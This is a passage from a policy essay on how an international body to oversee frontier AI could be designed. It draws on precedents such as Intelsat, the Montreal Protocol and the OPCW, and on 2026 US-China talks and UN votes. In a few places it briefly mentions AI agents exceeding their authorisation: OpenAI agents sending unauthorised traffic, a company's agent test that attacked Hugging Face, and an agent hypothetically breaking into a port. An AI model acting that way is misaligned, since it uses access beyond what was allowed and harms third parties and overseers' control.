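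Grant and Keohane find that treaty organisations are generally more accountable than firms, campaign groups or informal networks of officials, which is awkward for the step-by-step approach. In informal networks, it is often unclear who delegated the powers, the public sees little of what goes on, and officials who cooperate closely may collude against outsiders. The network of national AI institutes is one such network. However, treaty organisations do better mainly because states supervise and fund them, so they are accountable mostly to powerful states.

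More accountability can also make officials worse at their jobs. Grant and Keohane write that after years of criticism for building large dams, the World Bank was likely to avoid even beneficial ones. Similarly, an AI inspector blamed for every accident but never for a needless stop will order too many stops, while one who hears companies complain about every stop will order too few if nobody notices the near misses. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that reviewers of a company's decision should judge how it was made and not just how it turned out. The reviewers would ask whether people had disclosed the evidence, admitted their uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. An inspector's decisions could be reviewed in the same way.

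### When does such a body deserve support?

A body can be accountable to somebody and still have no good claim to be obeyed. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Keohane and the philosopher Allen Buchanan proposed a standard for deciding when a body has such a claim. They wanted a standard less demanding than perfect justice, because states disagree about justice and need to cooperate anyway. But they did not think the consent of states was enough, since many governments do not represent their people and weak states often have little choice.

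Under their standard, democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. It must not take part in serious violations of basic human rights, and it must provide benefits that people could not get without it. It loses legitimacy if a clearly better alternative is available without unreasonable difficulty or expense. Its conduct must broadly match its stated goals and procedures. It must also give outsiders enough reliable information to challenge its decisions and the terms on which it is accountable, because nobody can be sure in advance which goals and rules are right.

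A modest incident registry would easily meet much of this standard, because it would do some good without needing to coerce anyone. It would fall short on information if companies reported in confidence and the registry published only totals. A powerful charter body could offer larger benefits but would have more to justify, especially if it promised equal treatment but never inspected an American company.

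The requirement of democratic consent is hard to apply to AI. China's participation may matter more to the body's success than that of any democracy except the United States, yet under this standard China's consent does not count the way a democracy's does. Beijing would be unlikely to sign a charter that said so. Negotiators could still use the rest of the standard, and its requirement of continuing criticism suits a field where today's best test may be useless next year.

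### Who appoints, pays and dismisses the inspectors?

In the 1990s, UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons under a special commission, UNSCOM, which borrowed most of its staff from governments. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. This gave Iraq, which had already been obstructing the inspections, a good argument against them. When the Security Council replaced the commission that December, it required the new inspectors to be UN employees.

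The step-by-step approach would begin with an arrangement like the earlier one. National governments would appoint the testers, pay them and decide whether to keep them. An American official who told foreigners about a serious fault in an American model would depend on the US government for their salary. Embedded evaluators would be in an even weaker position if the company they were checking paid them.

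A charter can make the inspectors international employees, but that status did not protect José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who first directed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Member states reappointed him unanimously in 2000. Kingsbury and colleagues note that he then clashed with the United States over inspections of chemical facilities. American officials, whose government was paying more than a fifth of the organisation's budget, accused him of mismanagement, while Bustani said they wanted to stop him bringing Iraq into the convention. In April 2002 the members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions.

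Bustani complained to the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal set aside his dismissal and awarded him his remaining salary and 50,000 euros in damages. By then his successor had been in office for about a year, and the ruling could not restore the organisation's independence.

The drafters of an AI charter could learn from this by giving the director one long term with no reappointment, and allowing dismissal only after an independent panel finds serious misconduct. That would make a bad director harder to remove, which is a real drawback when the director can stop a billion-dollar project. A body built step by step could get some of the same protection by having several governments pay into a common fund for testers, so that no single government could dismiss a tester.

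Neither approach solves the shortage of experts. The people best able to inspect a frontier company have often worked for one and may want to work for one again. Even honest inspectors may be lenient with a likely future employer. Barring inspectors from joining an AI company for two years after they leave the inspectorate would help, but it would put off some of the best candidates unless the body paid them well. Rotating inspectors between companies would be easier, though they would need time to learn each new company's systems.

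### Who can challenge a decision to stop or permit a system?

A company that has to stop a training run knows immediately what it has lost and can afford lawyers. If the body wrongly allows a dangerous test, the people the test will harm do not yet know they will be affected. Letting only the parties in a case appeal would therefore bias the body towards granting permission.

Under the step-by-step approach, national authorities make the decisions, so national courts can review them. A company can already challenge the European Commission's AI Act decisions in the EU's courts. But a Kenyan port would have much more trouble persuading an American court to review an American regulator's failure to act. If the regulator had relied on a British test, the regulator could also blame the British institute, which had made no formal decision that anyone could appeal.

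A charter could create a single court for all these disputes. But founding treaties usually give international organisations immunity from national courts, so a charter that granted immunity without creating a court would make matters worse, because nobody could sue the body.

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was in roughly this position. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put him on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and governments froze his assets. He could not see the evidence or appeal to anyone independent at the UN. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU measure against him because it violated his basic rights, even though the measure carried out a Security Council decision. The Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to examine requests for removal from the list, and Kadi came off it in 2012. The UN had a full charter throughout, but the improvement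 came from an outside court, followed by the sort of procedural reform that administrative lawyers favour.

The World Bank has a useful model for handling victims' complaints. Since 1993, people who think one of its projects will harm them have been able to complain to an inspection panel, which investigates whether the Bank followed its own policies. The panel cannot stop the project, but complainants do not need their government's permission to start an investigation. An AI body could let a hospital or a port operator file a similar complaint after an incident, and let independent scientists ask for a review before an incident happens.

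How long an appeal takes could matter as much as its outcome, whoever hears it. If a company needs 150 days to train a model and an appeal takes a year, an order to stop that remains in force during the appeal can ruin a safe project. If the appeal suspends the order, the company can finish the model before the judges rule. A panel that gave a provisional ruling within a week would reduce both risks. When the panel could not rule that quickly, it would probably be safer for the body to keep the order in force and compensate companies that later won, but it would need enough money to pay them.

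### How are states without frontier companies represented?

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined participation in seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It found that 118 countries, most of them in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, had joined none of the initiatives, while only the G7 members had joined all seven. Several initiatives were by invitation only, so absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest. China's World AI Cooperation Organization has since brought in many African and Asian states, but it has announced no power over frontier companies.

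The September 2026 Security Council meeting on AI had a similar imbalance. A former OECD chief of staff complained in IPS Journal that, apart from the representatives of member countries, no speaker came from the Global South or civil society, and none was a woman. Yoshua Bengio was the only outside speaker who did not come from the industry.

Starting with the existing institutes would carry this imbalance into the new body. When their international network launched in November 2024, Kenya was its only African member. The network can admit more countries without amending a treaty, but most governments have no institute that could join. Even a seat may not help much. An IPS Journal article compares such a body with the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors cooperate well because they have roughly the same jobs and powers. Few countries have an AI ministry, and the article says those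 ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. One state might send an engineer to the AI body while another sends a diplomat who also covers other subjects.

A charter could guarantee seats for each region, and a common budget could pay for technical advisers for states that have none. The charter could also require two majorities for important decisions, one among all members and another among the states with frontier companies. Kenya and its allies could then block a rule that suited only the AI powers, but could not impose rules of their own. IPS Journal offers a narrower idea from the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, whose members adopt country assessments by consensus minus one, so the country under assessment cannot veto the report. Under this rule, the United States could take part in a review of its own oversight but could not block the findings unless an ally also objected.

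Charters do not always help small states, as the weighted votes in Forethought's draft treaty show. Many governments might get more from limited rights, such as the right to receive prompt warnings and to complain to an independent panel, than from a tiny share of the votes on every decision.

### Could the body become too powerful?

A body that controlled the most advanced AI might become more dangerous than the companies it replaced. Forethought takes this risk seriously in its proposal for a joint AI project, which would have at least a temporary monopoly on developing AGI because a developer without rivals could slow down for a few months at a critical point. An international project would spread power among more countries than one run by the American government alone, which would lower the risk of a dictatorship built on AI. But it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private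 companies would, making abuse easier.

Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies would be less likely to turn authoritarian than any single member, because each would fear the others and insist on checks. But one reason it gives for Washington to join is that the plan would let the United States entrench its dominance in AI. The other members should worry more if Washington finds that argument persuasive.

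Defenders of a charter reply that only limits written in advance can prevent such abuse. Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability, which works after the fact, from checks and balances, which stop someone from acting alone. An American president's veto is a check, while impeachment is a form of accountability that is useful only if Congress can still remove the president. Similarly, a council's threat to dismiss the director of an AI body would mean little if the director, or the country hosting the machines, already controlled a system that nobody else could match. Members would therefore need the checks in place before the body got the system.

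A body that only oversees AI would be much less dangerous, as it would have no models of its own. It could still abuse a power to license by setting requirements that only three companies could afford to meet, which would protect them from newcomers. Its records of unfixed security flaws would also be valuable to any intelligence agency. And if it grew step by step, governments might find each new power reasonable without ever voting on the combination. A charter could forbid the body to train models, keep copies of them or pass security flaws to spies, whatever other powers it later gained.

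Opponents have an equally serious worry that an untested charter will entrench the people who wrote it. Kingsbury and colleagues observe that smaller developing countries may already feel that international organisations administer them on behalf of industrialised countries, which face far less intrusive supervision. A charter can make that arrangement permanent and give it legal force. Forethought says it wants to avoid locking in major decisions, and its draft would be provisional, with a final arrangement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then, however, the United States could have held majority control for years, and the other members would have little to offer in a renegotiation.

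Krisch (2012), in *The Case for Pluralism in Postnational Law*, thinks an order with several competing authorities may suit divided loyalties better than a constitution with a single authority at the top. Kadi's case supports him, since a European court could help Kadi only because it refused to treat the Security Council as the final authority on his rights. A charter that made the AI body's own court supreme over all others would be tidier, but it would remove that protection. Under pluralism, however, a company could also look for a friendly national court to block a justified stop.

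Some clauses are more dangerous to entrench than others. A ban on the body training its own models would restrict the United States and Kenya alike, and negotiators don't need years of experience to see why it is sensible. They should be much more suspicious of clauses on permanent seats and vote shares, because those clauses let the drafters decide how much power to give themselves.

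## Can a charter provide for a small start and planned growth?

A charter can set the clauses that its drafters can judge without experience and leave others open. It must then specify who will fill the gaps, by what date, and what applies if they cannot agree. States have done this with framework conventions, with interim agreements they promised to renegotiate, and with clauses that make parts of a treaty easy to change. MacAskill has proposed a convention that would meet only once AI crossed a threshold. One treaty could combine all four designs.

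### Framework conventions

A framework convention leaves most detailed duties to later protocols. According to Villalobos and Maas, it usually has a clause on its objective, some broad duties that are vague but binding, and a standing conference of the members with a secretariat. The design depends on the conference, which gives members a regular place to negotiate protocols. Each protocol is a separate treaty that a member can accept or refuse, and outsiders usually have to join the parent convention before they can join a protocol.

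The case for using a framework convention for AI is partly political. Villalobos and Maas feared that the United States and its allies would write one treaty, with safety rules light enough to protect their lead, while China gathered the excluded countries around another that stressed sharing the benefits. Their fear looks reasonable, because China has since founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. A framework convention could commit both groups to general duties on safety and benefit-sharing, and leave model testing to a protocol.

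The remaining argument for a convention is about timing. When a technology is new, regulators know too little to write good rules, and by the time they know enough, the technology may be too entrenched to change. A convention would let governments start talking now and write each protocol once the science can support it.

The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste is a precedent for the strong early duties that Villalobos and Maas want. It has detailed rules on shipping waste abroad, but its drafters left a later protocol to settle who pays for damage. Members adopted that protocol in 1999, and it has still not come into force.

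For AI, Villalobos and Maas suggest banning a few very dangerous kinds of system and having an international organisation verify compliance from the start. If governments refused, the convention could create a basic checking system that the conference could strengthen without needing a protocol. It could also list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and make access to members' markets depend on compliance. Detailed duties can become outdated quickly. One of their examples, a ban on highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning, might now cover agents that companies sell for long tasks.

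Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose a smaller start in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. Their convention would state objectives and principles, create a conference, and leave other institutions to protocols so that governments could sign quickly. They sketch nine possible protocols, on subjects from access to AI tools to military use, and put the one on public safety first.

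The safety protocol would create a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a joint laboratory, and an adjudicator for disputes. A core group of states could adopt it before the rest. National authorities would license moderately risky systems under common standards, and the joint laboratory would handle the riskiest systems permitted.

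They try the design on two possible futures. If AI advances slowly and researchers learn to control it, national regulators do nearly all the work and the laboratory has little to do. If AI advances quickly and nobody can reliably control it, many of the most advanced systems move to the laboratory, and even the laboratory does not train the most powerful ones. The institutions are the same in both cases, and only the amount of AI in each risk category changes.

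This approach is an attractive way to handle uncertainty, but the safety protocol is nearly a full charter, because negotiators would still have to agree on who sits on the council, how it votes and who runs the laboratory. Cass-Beggs and colleagues concede that their plan needs arguably unprecedented cooperation and that much of the monitoring technology is not ready. A framework convention postpones the hardest bargaining, so its success depends heavily on whether anything makes the later talks easier.

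### Why did the ozone agreements grow faster than the climate ones?

Members of the Vienna Convention of 1985 promised to cooperate on research into the ozone layer and to exchange information, but the convention did not limit any chemical. Two and a half years later they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs (chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans) by the end of the century. Villalobos and Maas calculate that the protocol came into force only four months after the convention. But the Kyoto Protocol came into force 11 years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it.

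The Montreal Protocol's members can also tighten its limits without a new treaty. To cut a listed chemical faster, they first seek consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide. Since the early 1990s, that majority has had to include more than half of the developing countries and more than half of the others. The new limit, called an adjustment, normally binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

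In 1990 members used an adjustment to turn the 50 per cent cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. They have always reached consensus, though a reluctant government knows the others could outvote it.

Members of the climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they generally need consensus. Changing the Kyoto Protocol's targets also required ratification. In 2012 members agreed on new targets for 2013 to 2020, but the amendment containing them came into force on 31 December 2020, the day the targets expired. The United States never ratified the protocol. Under the Paris Agreement each country chooses its own target, and the United States has left that agreement twice.

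The adjustment clause is only part of the explanation. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the leading American producer expected to sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with non-members, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Governments could let a majority tighten the ozone rules because the rules would not cost them very much, whereas whole economies depended on fossil fuels.

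Frontier AI, like CFCs, has few producers. But a chemical company could stop making CFCs and sell something else, while an AI company that has to stop training more capable models has no obvious substitute to offer its investors. Rules on secure testing are much closer to the CFC case, since a company can isolate its test environments and still sell its models. States might therefore accept binding adjustments to containment standards long before they accept binding adjustments to limits on model capabilities.

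### Interim terms with a promise to renegotiate

Negotiators can also sign a complete agreement that they expect to replace. The best example is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the US Congress created a company, COMSAT, in August 1962 to build such a system with other countries, which the US government had not yet consulted. Two years later, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries had an interim agreement. It came into force the day it opened for signature, according to Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966).

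| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| **American votes** | About 60 per cent at first, and always more than half | No more than 40 per cent |
| **Management** | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition ending in 1979 |
| **Equal votes for states** | None | An assembly with one vote per country |
| **Separate regional systems** | Not allowed | Allowed after a set procedure |

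Even under the interim terms, the United States could not take the most important decisions alone. It needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes, which meant winning over at least one European country, because Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them. If members had not agreed on budgets, contracts or launches after 60 days, the United States needed only another 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

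European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted American control in return for satellite service, access to inventions and technical data, and a promise of new negotiations. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for better terms later. The Americans tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

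The interim agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and set a target of bringing them into force a year later. The conference opened in February 1969, and members agreed on a text in May 1971 after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. The new agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late. The old terms continued until then, so the United States kept its majority.

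The interim terms lasted eight and a half years, long enough for about twenty generations of AI models if a new one appears every 150 days. Members made some of the most lasting choices during those years. The United States got the type of satellite it wanted, one that stays above the same point on the Earth, partly because poorer countries and soldiers in the field could use it with simpler ground stations. Cutting the American vote in 1973 could not undo that choice. In an AI body, the early majority might choose the testing methods and approve the first very capable models.

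Forethought recommends Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build AGI, but admits the two cases differ in several ways. The United States might not trade away future influence if it expects its lead in AI to grow. AI also matters more to militaries than communications satellites did, and private companies lead its development. The United States depends on other countries for chips, which gives allies more bargaining power than they had in 1964 but could slow the talks.

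Intelsat also had a service to sell, and its members waited for better terms because satellite calls were useful in the meantime. A body that only oversees AI would have no such service, so it might need to offer members something else they can use, such as early warnings about security holes.

Intelsat's later history is slightly encouraging for oversight. When members turned it into a private company in 2001, they kept an intergovernmental organisation, ITSO, to check that the company met its public service duties. ITSO now has 149 member states. When the satellite operator SES bought Intelsat in July 2025, it took on those duties.

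### A convention that a threshold would trigger

The Call for Control proposes an institution that can convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. A Forethought piece by MacAskill outlines what such a meeting might do. The United States would pause frontier AI development for one month while governments drafted treaties. A panel of leading experts would decide when to start the pause, guided by technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. Any country that verifiably paused its own frontier development could send delegates, though the United States would probably still have the final say.

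The delegates would discuss limits on AI, new weapons, the ownership of resources in space and the possible rights of digital minds. MacAskill thinks politicians would find it easier to act in response to a definite starting point than to a gradual speed-up. By that point the evidence would be clearer, and AI might help with the drafting. If the leading American companies were several months ahead, they would still be ahead after a one-month pause.

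The panel would have to act at the right time. If it acted too early, leaders might not believe anything unusual was happening, but if it waited too long, one country might be so far ahead that it had no reason to bargain. A very sudden advance could be over before the delegates arrived, and ordinary diplomacy might be enough for a slow one.

If the American lead were only a few weeks, the US government would be tempted to break its promise. Rivals could also use the month to steal model weights. Forethought says it is unclear whether enforcement and the technical details would work in practice, and does not currently plan to develop the idea.

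Getting information to the panel is another difficulty. OpenAI took about two months to grasp the significance of its own agents' unauthorised traffic, and an outside panel would have noticed even later, or not at all. A threshold clause therefore needs a working system of incident reports and independent tests, which the step-by-step approach is a sensible way to build. The charter itself has to name the people who can declare that a model has crossed the threshold, and prevent the developer's own government from vetoing them.

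### Clauses for changing the rest of the treaty

Shipping is a good test of what changing the default can do. The 1960 treaty on safety at sea required two-thirds of its members to accept each amendment, and the amendments they adopted between 1966 and 1973 never came into force. Few governments opposed them, but ratification was slow. In the 1974 treaty, negotiators reversed the default for most technical annexes. A change now takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the members, or members with at least half of the world's merchant shipping, object.

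An AI body could use the same method for its list of tests or its definition of a serious incident. Using it for a computing threshold would be riskier, because lowering the threshold is as much a political decision as a technical one.

Review conferences are weaker because failing to agree usually changes nothing. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years to review it. In 2015 and 2022 they could not agree on a final document, and the treaty simply continued. A review date puts more pressure on governments if failing to agree leads to something they dislike.

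An expiry date creates that pressure. As bargaining theory predicts, states have less reason to hold out over terms that will soon end. But a useful agreement can also expire with nothing to replace it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. It expired in February 2026 without a successor. Intelsat's negotiators avoided this by keeping the old terms in force, so the United States benefited from every month of delay. Drafters have to decide which government a deadlock should hurt, and they should probably choose the one best able to end it.

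Provisional application reduces the initial delay by letting a state apply a treaty before ratifying it, or before enough other states have ratified it. The permanent *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* counted states that were applying it provisionally as parties. According to United Nations treaty records, the Netherlands, for example, ratified it in May 1973, with provisional effect from October 1971.

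Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a state can end provisional application by telling the others that it does not intend to join. Provisional application therefore suits a duty to send warnings much better than an arrangement in which governments give sensitive reports to a country that might leave the next day.

### An illustrative sequence for an AI body

The following clauses are an illustration of how these designs could fit together. No government has proposed them, and other numbers might work better.

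1. **Warnings from the first day.** States apply the charter provisionally from signature. If an AI system run from a member's territory harms people or computers in another country, the member must warn that country within 72 hours of learning about it. An independent panel hears complaints.
2. **A technical annex.** A committee defines serious incidents and capability thresholds. Its changes take effect after 60 days unless a third of the members object. Any change that loosens a threshold needs a two-thirds vote instead.
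3. **A trigger.** Five of nine appointed scientists can declare that a model has crossed a threshold. The member where the developer is based must then keep the model off the internet for 30 days, and all members must meet within seven.
4. **Protocols with deadlines.** Members must finish drafting a protocol on secure testing within one year and one on inspections within two. Each comes into force after ten ratifications, for the countries that have ratified it.
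5. **Interim votes.** For three years, important decisions need a majority of all members and a majority of those with frontier companies. The second requirement then lapses unless members agree on a permanent rule.
6. **Partial expiry.** If no protocol is in force after five years, the body closes, apart from the warning duty and the complaints panel. Two-thirds of the members can extend the deadline once, by a year.

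Suppose the United States is a member and an American model crosses a threshold eight months after the start, before any protocol exists. The scientists make their declaration, the American government has the company disconnect the model, and members meet within a week. The body has no international inspectors yet, so the American institute has to check the disconnection and other governments have to trust it. Members have 30 days to agree to apply the unfinished protocol on secure testing provisionally. If they cannot agree, the company may reconnect the model on the 31st day.

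The trigger would therefore produce a month's delay and a meeting, which is useful but far from control. If the United States had not joined, the trigger would produce only the meeting. Members could still warn their ports and hospitals, and the EU could restrict the model in its own market.

Now suppose the United States ratifies the charter and the protocol on secure testing but refuses the one on inspections. Ten other countries can still bring that protocol into force. Their inspectors might have few frontier companies to visit, but requiring American ratification would let Washington stop inspections everywhere. The EU could then make inspection a condition of selling the most capable models in Europe. Kenya would keep its right to a prompt American warning, because that right is in the charter itself.

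The voting clause might cause more trouble than the protocol. After three years, the United States and China would lose their separate say on important decisions, which gives them a reason to negotiate a permanent rule but also a reason to leave. In the Intelsat talks, the United States accepted fewer votes because it still wanted a global system that included its allies. An AI body would need to be valuable to the United States by the third year, or the clause would have to keep the double majority for longer.

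If members never agree on a protocol, most of the body closes after five or six years. Kenya keeps the warnings and the complaints panel, which is more than it has today, and no government can claim that inspections are coming. But closing the body would scatter staff and methods that might be badly needed after a disaster, as the IAEA's were after the discovery in Iraq. A government that dislikes oversight could also stall until the deadline. Letting the body continue would avoid both problems, but it could become another institution that meets for decades without deciding anything.

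### Can a framework become a substitute for action?

Villalobos and Maas favour the framework design, but they warn that it can create an illusion of comprehensive regulation that crowds out better solutions. They also warn that states may ratify the vague convention and then refuse the protocols that would give it content. They cite a review by Isak Stoddard and colleagues, who found that the climate convention's lack of concrete duties could be partly responsible for the slow cuts in emissions.

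The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück makes a more fundamental criticism. Governments often choose a framework because they are deadlocked on the details, so they will face the same disagreement when they negotiate the first protocol.

AI already has a framework convention. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, began work on it in spring 2022, and the talks took about two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026). Countries outside Europe took part, and the treaty opened for signature in September 2024. Villalobos and Maas object that most of its duties repeat existing international rules and that it makes exceptions for national security, private companies and work done before a system is deployed. The attack on Hugging Face came from a private company's test of its agents, so the treaty would probably have done little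 about it. A government that wanted to avoid stricter rules could still point to it as a binding AI treaty.

Defenders can reply that a weak framework does harm only if it displaces something stronger. In 1992 the United States opposed binding limits on emissions, so the realistic alternative to the climate convention may have been no treaty. A framework also sets a minimum, and governments can pass stricter laws at home, though some treat the minimum as all they have to do.

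Deadlines can make diplomats meet but not agree, so the most useful safeguard is to include at least one duty that is demanding from the first day. A duty to warn foreign victims within 72 hours would embarrass companies and governments almost immediately, and it needs no new science. If a government refuses even that, others will learn of its reluctance before they spend ten years negotiating an inspection protocol with it.

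## What makes each approach feasible, and which conditions hold now?

Both ways of starting an international AI body depend, to different degrees, on great-power consent, verification, national capacity, domestic law and time. Even a simple duty to warn foreign victims within 72 hours requires all five. Governments must accept the duty, and someone must notice when a warning is late. Officials in the country where the system runs must be able to question the company, and their law must let them pass on the answer. States must also arrange all this before the next serious incident.

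### Do the United States and China consent?

The charter-first approach depends more on American and Chinese consent, because both governments would have to accept the body's powers, voting rules and penalties all at once before it could start. Under the step-by-step approach, willing governments could begin sharing incident reports without the United States and China, but the reports would contain little about frontier companies.

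The US government has repeatedly rejected any global authority over AI. In February 2026 it expressed "strong objection" to the UN's scientific panel in its form at the time, according to the United Nations. The General Assembly still approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). At the Security Council in September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. In November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

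The United States treated the panel as a threat to sovereignty, even though the panel has no power over companies and is about as modest as an international body can be. This should worry supporters of small steps. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation used a similar argument against a UN resolution on military AI, which it thought might lead to "a global governance regime".

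Leicht's explanation in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, an essay that seems to date from 2025, is that the United States needs very little from other countries to govern AI. If Americans wanted stricter rules for their own companies, Congress or the states could pass them. Washington might want factories, military bases or help with export controls from its allies, but it doesn't want them to do more about AI regulation.

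China's government prefers the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called it "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" in 2024, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. The Russian outlet CNews reports that at the Security Council in September 2026, China called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety, and Fu accused some major powers of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly. This support has required little of China so far, because the UN's AI bodies cannot inspect a Chinese company. Asking Beijing to let foreign experts examine a test environment at Moonshot AI would test its consent much better.

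### What have Washington and Beijing agreed on with each other?

Leicht's explanation has an important exception. The United States has a reason to want warnings from China, because a Chinese AI system could break into American computers.

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They talked again in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week, they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called dialogue with the United States an "important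 pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China dialogue would let each side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, and that he expected them to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This is very close to the earliest stages of the step-by-step approach, but with only two members. If an American AI agent broke into a port in Shanghai, Beijing might hear about it through this channel, but the channel would not help the port in Kenya.

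Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a milder account from Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

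VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. A day later Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what these would contain or when negotiations would start. If the Super Intelligence Dialogue has held a separate session, neither government seems to have announced it.

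EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump gave his speech against global rules on the same day he met Xi, who used the meeting to urge coordination between the two countries. These positions can be reconciled because both leaders are willing to deal directly with each other. A deal between them would cover most frontier companies but leave every other country without a say.

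Even this limited cooperation depends on the wider relationship between the United States and China. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think new American restrictions on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal could strain it. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A warning channel can keep working during a tariff dispute, but negotiating a charter would take years and would have to continue through several such disputes.

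Domestic pressure could also change American policy. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay in November about losing control of superintelligence. Ansari is one Democrat in a House of 435 members, so her call is little more than a sign of that pressure.

### Why did the UN split in November?

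The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. Russia's UN mission dates the vote to 24 November and counts 42 abstentions, according to the Russian site 72news.ru. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release from the following day, reports the same votes for and against but 47 abstentions.

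The 13-point draft supports the work of the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue and affirms the UN's central role in discussing AI. It leaves out military uses and warns against a few companies and states monopolising the technology. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and China, India and Brazil voted for it. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the result as a victory over Western opposition in Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). The full Assembly is due to consider the text in December.

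The 57 countries that voted no did not necessarily oppose international oversight. Norway was among them, even though its prime minister helped launch the Call for Control. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks on it had properly begun. The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches.

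The 79 countries that voted yes are not united in favour of a powerful AI body. The draft would not let anyone inspect a company, and Mexico, for example, asked others to respect the mandates the General Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue.

The vote does show how hard it would be to negotiate a charter in a conference open to every UN member. Governments that agree on much about AI safety could not agree on a text that mainly supported two existing bodies, partly because of who had written it. A charter would also have to settle voting, penalties and inspections.

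Britain hopes to avoid some of these quarrels by using the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and the EU. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its leaders to agree a "pact" on common AI standards at their summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek site Enikos. One senior figure described the approach as almost a coalition of the willing. Few people know what form the pact would take, and it would still need American and Chinese approval. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis. The 2009 London summit created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators under a charter that is not legally binding. If Burnham succeeds, the result will probably resemble that board more than a treaty organisation.

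### What can one state check about another?

A charter that sets limits on training requires verification from the day those limits take effect. Under the step-by-step approach, states can start by exchanging reports and later learn how to check them, though at first they will not know how much companies are leaving out.

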